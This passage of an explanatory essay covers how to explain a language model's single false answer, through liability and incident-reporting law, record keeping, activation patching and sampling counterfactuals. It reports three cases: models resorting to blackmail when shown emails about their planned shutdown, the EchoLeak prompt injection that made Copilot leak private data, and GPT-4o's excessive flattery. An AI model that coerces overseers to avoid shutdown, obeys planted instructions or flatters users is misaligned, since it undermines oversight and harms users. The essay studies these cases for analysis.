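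Interpretability researchers can reasonably reply that if investigators never examine the model's part, they will write "the model erred" and stop, just as investigators stopped at "operator error" in the reports Leveson criticises. Leveson's remedy was to find out what the operators knew and why their actions seemed reasonable to them. The nearest equivalent for a model is to trace which information reached the answer and what the model did with it.

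In 2025, researchers found a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, named EchoLeak, that let an attacker send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues could name the malicious email and the weak filters as factors, but they could not tell whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's request or had distinguished them and obeyed anyway. The first fault might call for clearer marking of untrusted text, and the second for more training on whose instructions to follow.

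The model's written reasoning could help decide between the hypotheses, but Ezell and colleagues warn that it does not always match the reasoning that produced the output. If researchers found a feature that marked text as coming from an outsider, and it was active while Copilot read the email, that would count against the first hypothesis. They would still have to show that the feature normally affects which instructions Copilot follows.

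Change logs have limits too. In April 2025, GPT-4o became excessively flattering after an OpenAI update. OpenAI knew what it had changed but was still unsure of the cause. It suggested that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, might together have "played a part in tipping the scales", so it had to find out what they did in combination. Interpretability is most useful to an investigator in cases like this, where the records leave several hypotheses open and each would call for a different fix.

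### What a court would ask

A court hearing a claim for damages usually starts with the but-for test. The claimant normally has to show only that the harm would probably not have happened without the defendant's fault.

Averages can sometimes meet this standard. In Eftekharizadeh's experiment, the models chose a particular wrong option about 22 percent of the time on their own and about 88 percent of the time after reading a sentence that said an expert favoured it. Out of 100 questions with the sentence, at most 22 of the 88 wrong choices would have occurred anyway, so the sentence was a but-for cause of at least 66 of them, or 75 percent. A court with no other evidence could conclude that the sentence probably caused the wrong answer at issue. Running that question again without the sentence would be better, since the answer may be one of those that would have occurred anyway.

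The but-for test also fails in law when a result is overdetermined. If two people carelessly start fires that merge and burn down a house, each can say that the other's fire would have burned it anyway. Some American courts ask instead whether each fire was a "substantial factor" in the loss. Legal scholars have proposed a more exact test, which Richard Wright named NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result but would not have been sufficient without it.

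In the toy network's failing run, A = 1 and R = 1 are together enough to produce the false answer, because D is then at least 1 whatever the value of B. R = 1 is not enough by itself, so A is a cause under NESS even though it fails the but-for test. In the overdetermined version, where A and B are both active, each is a cause under NESS for the same reason. B = 0 in the original version is not a cause, because any set of conditions that is enough with B = 0 is also enough without it.

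The NESS test gives the same results on these cases as Halpern and Pearl's older definitions and, like them, depends on the choice of variables. A court would care whether the defect was in the developer's model, the deployer's instructions or a third party's data, but is unlikely to care which attention head was a NESS cause. The test can distinguish those three sources if there is enough evidence to tell them apart.

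The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes the evidence easier to obtain. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A person who has suffered injury, property damage or the loss of private data must still prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them. The directive does not cover a false answer that led to none of these three kinds of harm.

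Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. Two further presumptions concern causation:

- If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.
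- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court presumes whichever of them the claimant cannot prove.

The directive's preamble gives an example of such difficulty, in which the claimant could prove a causal link only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

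The first presumption replaces proof about the single case with a type-level fact about what usually follows from a defect. The second shifts much of the work of explaining a single output from the injured person to the company. A company that can rerun the exact conversation and show that the answer would have been the same without the alleged defect can defend itself much more easily than one that deleted the record.

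### Duties to report an incident

The EU's AI Act defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The word "indirectly" covers an answer that did harm only because a person acted on it.

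Under Article 73, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due within 15 days of the provider learning of the incident, or within 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate. Before it tells the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This restriction is a legal version of the first of the seven tests. It could conflict with repairing a fault at once, unless the provider saves a copy of the faulty version.

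The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, did not change Article 73, so the duty starts on the Act's general starting date, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives as 2 August 2026. But the duty covers only high-risk systems, and the omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Until they apply, it is hard to see which systems the duty binds.

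Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents. This duty is more relevant to language models. A draft of the code of practice for these providers, quoted by Ezell and colleagues, calls for providers to describe the outputs that led to an incident and "the factors that contributed to their generation". Regulators are thus already asking why a model produced a particular output, but Ezell and colleagues note that the EU had not explained how to do this analysis.

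The omnibus also strengthened the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) allows the office to order companies to retain data, give it access to their systems and explain how those systems work. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these powers cover systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. They could therefore apply to most of the leading chatbots.

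An incident report under the AI Act has several purposes, unlike an Annex 13 investigation, which has only one. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), these include giving authorities an early warning and holding providers accountable. A company that expects its causal analysis to be used against it has a reason to keep that analysis vague, which is the problem aviation tried to avoid.

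In the United States, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of the largest models must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is an imminent danger. The term covers events such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model, so most false answers are far too minor to qualify. New York has passed a similar law, due to take effect in January 2027. Federal reporting duties apply to particular products. For example, makers of medical devices, including AI software, must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to.

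### What to keep for a later analysis

None of these duties helps much if nobody kept the run. Ezell and colleagues propose detailed records for agents. For a single false answer, a later investigator would need at least these:

| Record | Why a later analysis needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the weights | Patching results and circuits hold only for the weights on which researchers obtained them |
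| Everything the model received, including the system prompt, earlier conversation, retrieved text and formatting | One added sentence can change the answer |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature, and the random seed | A rerun may otherwise draw a different answer from the same probabilities |
| Tool requests, results and errors | A web page or customer record may have changed since |
| Scaffolding version and a log of recent changes | The cause may be a change outside the model, as with Grok |
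| The full output, including any written reasoning | The investigator has to check that the rerun matches the original |

Storing the probabilities of the most likely candidates for each output token would also help, because a rerun may not match exactly even with the seed. Small numerical differences between machines can change a close choice.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports include the model version, temperature and seed. Because full logs often contain private information, they recommend that companies store the logs and share them with investigators on request. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its policies, and both Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to keep nothing for some customers. If a customer takes six weeks to notice that an answer was false, the record may already be gone.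 Ezell and colleagues recommend a default storage period that companies extend when an incident needs investigation, and longer storage from the start for risky uses, such as agents that make financial decisions.

Investigators also need access to the model. For severe incidents, Ezell and colleagues suggest letting them work on the company's premises or through a special interface that exposes the model's internals. An outsider with only the logs can delete a line from the prompt and rerun it if the company still offers that version of the model, but can't patch an attention head without access to the internals.

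## Do measurements on one prompt find the real causes?

An investigator with access to a model's internals can patch every attention head on the failing prompt and rank the heads by how much each patch changes the answer. But the ranking may not correctly identify what caused the error. A head that contributed to the error can score zero because another head takes over its role when it is patched, and a quick estimate of the patch effects can rank an important head far too low. These problems also affect studies of whole classes of prompts, but some are worse when there is only one prompt.

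### Causes that cover for one another

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that interpretability researchers have adopted Lewis's counterfactual theory of causation along with its weaknesses. One weakness is its handling of overdetermination. If two neurons are each enough to produce an effect, a search that removes one neuron at a time will miss both. Engineers can delete many parts of a trained network with little loss of performance, so these networks contain a lot of redundancy, and Mueller expects such searches to miss causes regularly. A model may also store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. The searches would then mostly miss those kinds, which would do more harm than missing causes at random.

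Mueller admits that nobody had yet shown this strict form of overdetermination in a large language model. Components that favour the same answer usually each add to its score, so removing one visibly lowers the logit difference.

That is reassuring only if the aim is to explain the logit difference. Suppose three heads each add 1 to a logit difference that would be −0.5 without them. The difference is 2.5 with all three heads, 1.5 with two and 0.5 with one. If the program always picks the top word, it gives the false answer unless all three heads are removed, so no single head or pair passes the but-for test. The chosen word may therefore often be overdetermined even where the logit difference rarely is. An investigator can detect such cases on a single prompt by checking both how much the logit difference changed and whether the word changed.

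### Chains that do not carry through

Circuits and attribution graphs describe chains of influence. Mueller's other objection is that someone may verify every link and still be wrong about the whole chain, because dependence is not what philosophers call *transitive*. In an example by the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who notices it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking. But the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved, so the survival does not depend on the boulder.

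In the toy network, the chain from A to the false answer runs through M, the variable that carries A's signal, and has the same gap. Lewis's theory counts A as a cause because of that chain, and by the same rule it would count the boulder as a cause of the hiker's survival.

Halpern worked out when a chain from X through Y to Z does carry through. It is enough that:

- setting X to x₁ makes Y equal y₁, which makes Z equal z₁;
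- setting X to x₂ makes Y equal y₂, and x₂ and y₂ together make Z equal something other than z₁.

The chain from A through M to the answer fails the second condition, because setting A to 0 makes M equal 0 but the answer is still false. Halpern's other guarantee requires that X can give Y any of its values and that every route from X to Z passes through Y. It doesn't apply here either, because the route through B bypasses M. Mueller doubts that either set of conditions often holds in a real network, because a single neuron rarely determines another's value by itself and the number of routes grows with every layer. Every route from earlier layers to later ones does pass through the whole residual stream after a layer, but that unit is too large to explain much.

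This problem is easier to handle on one prompt than over a class of prompts. The investigator can patch the first component in the chain and see whether the answer changes on that prompt, but the same chain may affect the answer on only some of the prompts in a class.

Leaving out components that don't affect the answer can hide what activates the components that do. Mueller re-examined a published circuit for how the small model Pythia-70M continues a numbered list with "4". An important part of the circuit was a feature for the next item in a sequence, but the circuit had no connections leading into it, because the method kept only features that affected the final answer. Mueller reran the search with that feature's activation as the target and found a chain from features for particular numbers, through features for lists of numbers, to features for increasing sequences. The search also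 returned features that respond inside citations, probably because the example texts contained many citations. Mueller recommends using more varied prompts to filter out such accidents, but someone with a single failing prompt doesn't have them.

### Backup heads in real models

The best-known backups are in GPT-2 small, in the circuit for sentences like the one about John and Mary. Three "name-mover" heads help write the recipient's name to the output, and when researchers removed them, eight other heads took over. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the right name led the wrong one by 2.57 logits with the three heads in place. Without them it still led by 2.29, because the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. By a but-for test, the three main heads would account for only 11 percent of the lead.

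That circuit concerns one narrow task. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in ordinary text, using several families of models up to Llama-7B. They compared what a head adds directly to the logit of the correct next word with how far that logit falls when the head's output is replaced with its output on an unrelated text. If a head adds 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. They call this *self-repair*, and found it for many heads in the later layers.

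Some of this repair comes from rescaling and involves no backup. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number that reflects the stream's overall size. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow. Suppose a word's logit is 15, of which the head contributes 0.5. If rescaling enlarges the remaining 14.5 by 2 percent, the new logit is 14.79, a drop of 0.21 instead of 0.5. By Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate, this effect alone makes up for about 30 percent of a removed head's direct contribution. But it enlarges all the logits by roughly the same factor, so it can hardly change which word ranks first, and it matters little if the question is only whether the model would still have answered "Chicago".

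Rushing and Nanda also found neurons that normally cancel part of what a head writes. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The right measure of the head's effect is arguably 0.3, because the neuron normally cancels the other 0.7.

The amount of repair varied greatly from word to word, even for a single head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction. The neurons responsible also varied. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16 percent of the words examined.

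This variation weakens a claim about one prompt more than a claim about a class of prompts. Rushing and Nanda argue that most circuit research can tolerate self-repair because the repair is incomplete on average and a few heads matter far more than the rest, so the important heads still stand out. But on a single prompt the repair may be complete, and an average over other prompts won't reveal that.

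More recent experiments have found backups in other models. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) studied ten heads in Pythia-410M that retrieve earlier text, removing them one at a time. The response of the backup heads grew, while heads that normally suppress copying almost stopped doing so. The paper also found repair in OPT and Llama models. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected later heads did not produce the same response in the backups as removing the retrieval heads entirely. The backups' response apparently depends on intermediate steps, which makes the single link from A to B in the toy network too simple. All of these are open models, and none is close in size to the largest commercial systems.

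### How far the quick estimates are off

Attribution patching adds a different kind of error because it estimates the effect of a patch without carrying it out. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared its estimates with the results of exact patching for single attention heads in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Across 14 combinations of model and task, the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects was between 7 and 69 percent of the range of true effects.

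Earlier repairs to the method had concentrated on curvature near the patched component. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds. They measured that response's curvature at 2 to 66 times the local curvature, with almost no correlation between the two. Their correction adds the next term of the Taylor expansion:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · g + ½ (a′ − a) · H(a′ − a)

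As before, a is the activation in the run that receives the patch, a′ is its replacement and g is the gradient. H, the *Hessian*, describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes. Computing the extra term takes one more backward pass. If the patch makes a large change, the method splits that change into several smaller steps and corrects each one.

The earlier example of saturated attention shows why the steps matter. A head's attention to one position fell by 88 percentage points, but the plain gradient predicted a fall of 2. Adding the second term once raises the predicted fall to 10, and using five corrected steps raises it to 92. The results on real models were more mixed.

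| Model and task | Error of attribution patching (%) | After one correction (%) | After five-step correction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, naming the recipient | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, naming the recipient | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, naming the recipient | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

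The correction helped little on factual prompts, which are the most similar to the Eiffel Tower question. Integrated gradients did no better on Gemma-2-2B, leaving an error of 40.6 percent. The contrast prompts may be part of the reason, since Zhang and Wang made them by replacing the third token with a random one. On a smaller set of prompts that swapped one landmark for another, a single correction cut the average error by 54 percent in GPT-2 and 59 percent in Pythia-410M.

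An investigator studying attention heads on a single prompt can avoid these errors by patching each head exactly. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so this takes 1,024 runs. A researcher with 200 prompts would need 204,800 runs and has much more reason to estimate. Patching every connection between components also takes many more runs, since even small models have far more connections than heads.

### The same connection on another prompt

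Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much these effects vary between prompts. They calculated the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on each prompt of a task. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average effect. When they estimated the effects with edge attribution patching (EAP) instead, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

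Variation in the exact effects mainly harms claims about a class of prompts, because the average then describes many individual prompts badly. Méloux and colleagues note that the effect for one prompt and one contrast prompt is a definite quantity that anyone can compute. The extra variation from EAP is a bigger problem for a single prompt, because there is nothing to average.

The circuits built from such scores were unstable too. Méloux and colleagues resampled each dataset 100 times, leaving out some prompts and repeating others, and used integrated gradients to find a circuit for each sample. They measured the overlap of two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap was 0.56, compared with 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts instead. Changing the method's settings could lower the overlap much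 further. In a small Llama model, on a task about completing years, one combination of settings produced a circuit whose overlap with the most typical one was only 0.09.

They suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 such samples exceeds 0.8. This test doesn't work for a single prompt, because every sample would contain the same prompt. An investigator can instead vary the contrast prompt and the settings, and report how much of the circuit remains.

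### Many circuits for the same behaviour

Better measurements might not identify a unique circuit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It contained 85 circuits that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit had, on average, 536 possible interpretations of which logical operations its neurons performed. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000.

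These networks are not language models, and the number of explanations fell when a network had to learn several tasks at once. A model that does thousands of things might have fewer alternative explanations, but nobody can list all its circuits to check.

Identifying the algorithm a model used is harder from one prompt than from many. Any circuit that matches the network on every input also matches it on one, and other circuits may match it only on that one. Each neuron also takes just one value on that input, and many different operations could have produced that value. This weakens a claim such as "the model carried out this algorithm when it answered Chicago". It is less of a problem for the claim that a particular head was a but-for cause, because the network's equations determine whether it was, once the investigator has chosen the variables and the replacement value.

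Researchers usually choose among candidate circuits by their faithfulness scores. The 2024 re-examination of GPT-2 small's circuit found that these scores depend on how one removes the rest of the model. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the better of two circuits of equal size still gets the better score. They took the circuits from four automatic search methods on four tasks. They called a circuit better if it gave the same answers as the full model, including its mistakes, on more of 100 new prompts, except on the year-completion task, where they counted correct answers. The worse circuit had the better score in 13 to 24 percent of pairs, depending on the search method.

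The results depended heavily on how the rest of the model was removed. Geng and colleagues also made their own variants of a known circuit for completing a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. The worse variant scored higher in 4.4 percent of pairs when the excluded connections carried values from another prompt, and in 53.4 percent when they carried zeros. In either case, the remaining components receive unfamiliar inputs, which may change how they behave. To check this explanation, the researchers restored some of the original values outside the circuits in 100 misjudged pairs, which corrected the ranking in 96 of them.

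The same distortion affects a circuit for one prompt, where a single badly chosen contrast prompt can determine which circuit is selected. Patching one head disturbs the run much less, because nearly every other component still starts from its original input. For a single answer, a short list of individually patched heads is therefore better evidence than a circuit that looks complete.

### Remedies and how well they work

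Researchers have tested the available remedies almost entirely by averaging results over many prompts, so we partly have to infer how well these remedies work for a single answer.

**Exact patching of the top candidates** removes the estimation error for every component on the shortlist, but the shortlist may miss components with large effects. On factual prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and Wang found that the top five heads by attribution patching included fewer than half of the true top five. In GPT-2 small, a head that detects repeated words had the seventh-largest effect in the recipient task, but attribution patching ranked it 27th, and the correction moved it up only to 12th. A longer shortlist takes little extra compute and makes such omissions less likely.

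Zhang and Wang also propose a warning score, the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89 percent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40 percent of all components. Neither the correction nor the score accounts for backups, because the estimates are checked against the effect of patching one component at a time.

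GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 triples, so an investigator could patch every pair on one prompt, and perhaps every triple. Larger groups require a shortcut, such as building the group one head at a time, each time adding the head that has the most effect. Gong and colleagues found that removing the three name-movers and their eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

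They also found a more efficient way to locate backups. For each remaining head, they compare the effect of removing it before and after the main heads are removed. In the toy network, removing B changes nothing while A is active, but removing B once A is gone lowers D from 1 to −1. When one of the eight known backups was paired with another head chosen at random, this comparison ranked the backup higher 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best score computed from the intact model. In tests on four kinds of heads, the ranking agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The method finds candidates that the investigator still has to test.

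Halpern's 2015 definition calls for testing a cause while holding its backups at their actual values. Removing the three name-movers lowered the right name's lead by 0.28. When Gong and colleagues also froze the eight backups at their original outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57, so the three heads were about three times as important as the plain test suggested. Freezing has to be selective. If the investigator also freezes neurons that were cancelling part of a head's output, the test overstates the head's importance by counting a contribution that never reached the answer.

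Mueller recommends patching in both directions, and Gong and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues used it in 2025 to recover redundant paths that standard circuit searches miss. Mueller's version includes setting an inactive component to a high value to see whether the behaviour appears. This helps find everything that could produce an error, but it can mislead someone investigating one answer. In the toy network's no-cue run, setting B to 1 produces the false answer, although B was idle when the error occurred. Copying B's actual value of 0 from the failing run changes nothing, which is the correct result. To find a token-level cause, the investigator should inject only values that occurred in the failing run.

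**Repeating over paraphrases.** Méloux and colleagues measured an encouraging overlap of 0.80, but each of their circuits came from a whole dataset. Wu and Barez used paraphrases to find circuits for single prompts, then tested those circuits on the original prompts. A paraphrase is useful to an investigator only if the model still gives the false answer. A head that matters on every such paraphrase probably responds to something the paraphrases share.

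### A test with planted errors

The weakness of all these comparisons is that they check one measurement against another, or against a circuit that earlier researchers found with similar tools. A better test would start from errors whose causes the experimenters had built in. In 2024, Mueller proposed a step in this direction by calling for shared toy models with built-in overdetermination and preemption.

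Two studies have done parts of such a test. Geng and colleagues took ten of their fourteen tasks from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with known mechanisms. Some circuits scored higher than the known mechanism even though they reproduced the model's behaviour less well. But the researchers scored every circuit over 100 prompts and did not investigate what caused any single answer. Lindsey and colleagues did trace a single answer, from a model with a planted error, a habit of recommending chocolate that its developers had trained into it. They knew what the training had rewarded but not which components produced the habit, so they could not check whether the graph showed the right components.

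To decide between the patching view and the view that only classes can be explained, experimenters would need many failing prompts in one model, each with a known faulty component. Some faulty components should have a working backup and others should not. The experimenters would give an investigator one failing prompt and one contrast prompt at a time, and count how often the investigator named the right component. A second investigator would get only averages over the whole class.

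If the first investigator did better, especially on faults that affect only a few prompts, it would be hard to argue that single answers have no explanation of their own. If the first investigator failed even where there was no backup, there would be good reason to distrust one-prompt measurements. Success in small artificial models would not show that these measurements work in large ones. In Geng and colleagues' comparison, which used circuits from automatic searches and values from other prompts, the faithfulness score ranked the worse circuit higher in 8.7 percent of pairs in the artificial models and 18.0 percent in ordinary language models.

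## Was the false answer determined or drawn by chance?

Patching, circuits and attribution graphs can explain why a false answer scored as high as it did. If a program then samples from the scores, the scores alone don't determine which answer the user sees, and a single output may be one the model rarely produces.

Suppose a model can give only two answers, and the false one has a probability of 0.3 on the failing prompt and 0.1 on the contrast prompt. Interpretability methods address why the probability was 0.3 on the failing prompt. The false answer's logit is 0.85 below the true one's on that prompt and 2.20 below it on the contrast prompt, so a patching experiment has to account for a difference of 1.35. Nothing inside the network explains why the program drew the false answer when the true one was more than twice as likely, because the draw happens after the network has produced its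 output.

The investigator should first check that the probability of a false answer differs between the two prompts. If it were 0.3 on both, one run of each would still give a false answer on the first and a true one on the second 21 percent of the time. Running each prompt 100 times would usually measure a rate of 0.3 to within 0.09. If the false answer does not recur in 100 runs, its probability is probably below 3 percent.

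### The sampler's random number as a variable

A simple sampler divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, one for each token and as long as that token's probability. It then draws a random number U and picks the token whose interval contains U. If the false answer comes first in the sampler's list, the example works out like this:

| Random number U | Share of draws | Failing prompt | Contrast prompt |
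|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 10% | false | false |
| From 0.1 to 0.3 | 20% | false | true |
| Above 0.3 | 70% | true | true |

With U as a variable in the structural-equation model, the equations again have one solution for each prompt and value of U. If U was 0.2, the language model would have answered the contrast prompt truthfully, so the difference in wording is a but-for cause of the false answer. If U was 0.05, it would have given the false answer to both prompts.

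Most records don't include U. From the false answer, we know only that U was below 0.3, and every value in that range is equally likely. With the same U, the contrast prompt would have produced the true answer if U was above 0.1, which has a probability of (0.3 − 0.1)/0.3 = 2/3. A new run of the contrast prompt has a 90 percent chance of producing the true answer, because its U is drawn afresh and can also be above 0.3.

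*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) and *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) apply this idea to real language models using the *Gumbel-max* method. The sampler draws a separate random number for every token in the vocabulary, adds it to that token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution and can be computed as −ln(−ln u), where u is a uniform random number. Each token is then picked with exactly the probability the model gives it. In the example, the sampler picks the false answer on the failing prompt if that answer's random number exceeds the true answer's by more than 0.85. On the contrast prompt, the difference must be more than 2.20. Using the same random numbers for both prompts gives 2/3 again.

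Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at every token, so they can reproduce the same random numbers exactly. If they resumed from the middle of an answer with the original seed, the sequence of random numbers would start over and no longer match the tokens.

Ravfogel and colleagues give an algorithm for text whose noise was not saved. It uses the text and the logits to infer noise values that could have produced the text, which is the abduction step of Pearl's method. They edited GPT-2 XL to place the Louvre in Rome and took 75 sentences in which the unedited model had placed it in Paris. When the edited model regenerated these sentences with the inferred noise, it placed the museum in Rome in 54.6 percent of them and in Paris in the rest. Other details also changed. In one sentence, the museum's founding date moved from 1308 to 1108 and its founder became a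 pope.

### The probability of necessity

The figure of 2/3 is an example of what Judea Pearl calls the *probability of necessity*: given that a suspected cause and an effect both occurred, the probability that the effect would not have occurred without the cause. Let p be the probability of the effect with the cause and p′ its probability without it. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show that the probability of necessity is

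(p − p′)/p

under two assumptions. One is that no hidden factor influences both the cause and the effect, which an investigator can ensure by choosing the prompts. The other is *monotonicity*, which here means that no random number would give the true answer on the failing prompt and the false one on the contrast prompt.

The formula also equals 1 − p′/p, so it exceeds one half whenever the cause more than doubles the risk. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required a doubled risk before holding someone responsible. Without monotonicity, the formula gives only a lower limit, and the upper limit is min(p, 1 − p′)/p. In the example, the probability of necessity could then be anywhere from 2/3 to 1.

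A sampler could reach the upper limit by giving the false answer when U is below 0.3 on the failing prompt and when U is above 0.9 on the contrast prompt. Both prompts would keep their correct probabilities, but every random number that produced the error would have given the true answer on the contrast prompt. The figure of 0.9, which is also in the range, would be correct if the two runs used independent random numbers. Resampling cannot show which figure is correct, because all of these samplers produce the same frequencies.

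A sampler that sorts tokens by probability before drawing could break monotonicity in practice. Suppose the false answer has a probability of 0.6 on the failing prompt and 0.1 on the contrast prompt. It comes first in the list on the failing prompt, where the sampler draws it if U is below 0.6, and last on the contrast prompt, where the sampler draws it if U is above 0.9. No value of U gives the false answer on both prompts, so the probability of necessity is 1, whereas the formula gives 5/6.

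With more than two possible outcomes, even a sampler that lists them in a fixed order can give strange results. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives an example in which an intervention changes the probabilities of four outcomes from 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Outcome 2 occurred under the original probabilities. If the sampler lists the outcomes in numerical order, the same random number gives outcome 3 under the new ones. If it lists 4 before 3, that number gives outcome 4. The change to outcome 3 is hard to accept because the intervention made outcome 3 less likely and left outcome 2 as likely as before.

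Oberst and Sontag therefore propose *counterfactual stability*, which allows a switch to another outcome only if the intervention multiplied that outcome's probability by a larger factor than it did the probability of the outcome that occurred. When there are only two outcomes, counterfactual stability implies monotonicity. The Gumbel-max method satisfies counterfactual stability. In the four-outcome example, the method keeps outcome 2 about 77 percent of the time and otherwise switches to outcome 4.

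Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that Gumbel-max is not the only method that satisfies stability. Gumbel noise is the only option if one also assumes that every token's noise is independent and follows the same distribution. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that keeping the noise always raises the probability of the token that the model produced. In the two-answer example, it raises the false answer's probability on the contrast prompt from 0.1 to 1/3. That is reasonable if the token means the same thing in both runs. But if the model answered "B" to a multiple-choice question and the contrast prompt reorders the options, the old noise still favours "B", which now stands for another answer.

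In a real incident, one particular program drew the token, so the investigator doesn't have to choose the most natural sampler. With that program's code and the saved state of its generator, the investigator can replace the 2/3 with a yes or no. *DiFR* (2025) describes how to check such a record by recomputing the Gumbel noise from the stated seed and measuring how far the recorded token falls short of the token that noise should have selected.

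### How one draw steers the next

In a longer answer, each token the sampler picks becomes part of the input for the next. Chatzi and colleagues had a small Llama model write a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a treasure island and ends up alone. They changed her name to Maeve in the opening sentence and regenerated the rest with the same noise. The next sentence stayed the same, but the story then drifted, and Maeve ended up reunited with her lost love. Deleting the word "trusty" from the description of her ship changed only the last few words.

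Across 4,000 edited answers, text regenerated with the saved noise stayed closer to the original than text regenerated with fresh noise. But once the wording has diverged, the noise saved for the fortieth token, for example, is applied to a different sentence, and it is no longer clear what keeping it fixed achieves.

Studies of *reasoning models*, which write out their working before they answer, therefore mostly resample with fresh noise. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used ten mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect piece of reasoning for each problem, with an average length of 144 sentences. To test a sentence, they:

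1. Cut the text just before it.
2. Let the model continue to a final answer 100 times.
3. Kept the continuations whose next sentence differed in meaning from the original.
4. Compared their final answers with those from 100 continuations that included the original sentence, using the KL divergence.

Sentences that made a plan or backtracked mattered more than sentences that recalled a fact or did a calculation. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20, which overlooks that the leading 6 needs only three bits. Over sentences 6 to 12, the share of continuations that reached the correct answer, 19, fell steadily. It jumped at sentence 13, where the model began converting the number to decimal. An older test, in which the model is interrupted and must answer at once, doesn't reveal the importance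 of this sentence because the model hasn't yet done the conversion.

Bogdan and colleagues admit that their method doesn't fully handle overdetermination, where different paths lead to the same later sentence. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) address one form of this problem, in which a model repeats a deleted idea later on. They resample until the idea no longer reappears, count the attempts, and measure the effect only on text that doesn't contain the idea at all.

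They tried this on a test in which a model is given company emails showing that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Four models sometimes responded with blackmail, and their reasoning included sentences about their own survival. It took one to four attempts to remove these sentences, and removing them hardly changed the outcomes. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect. A reader who had only the original text might easily have attributed the blackmail to the remarks about survival.

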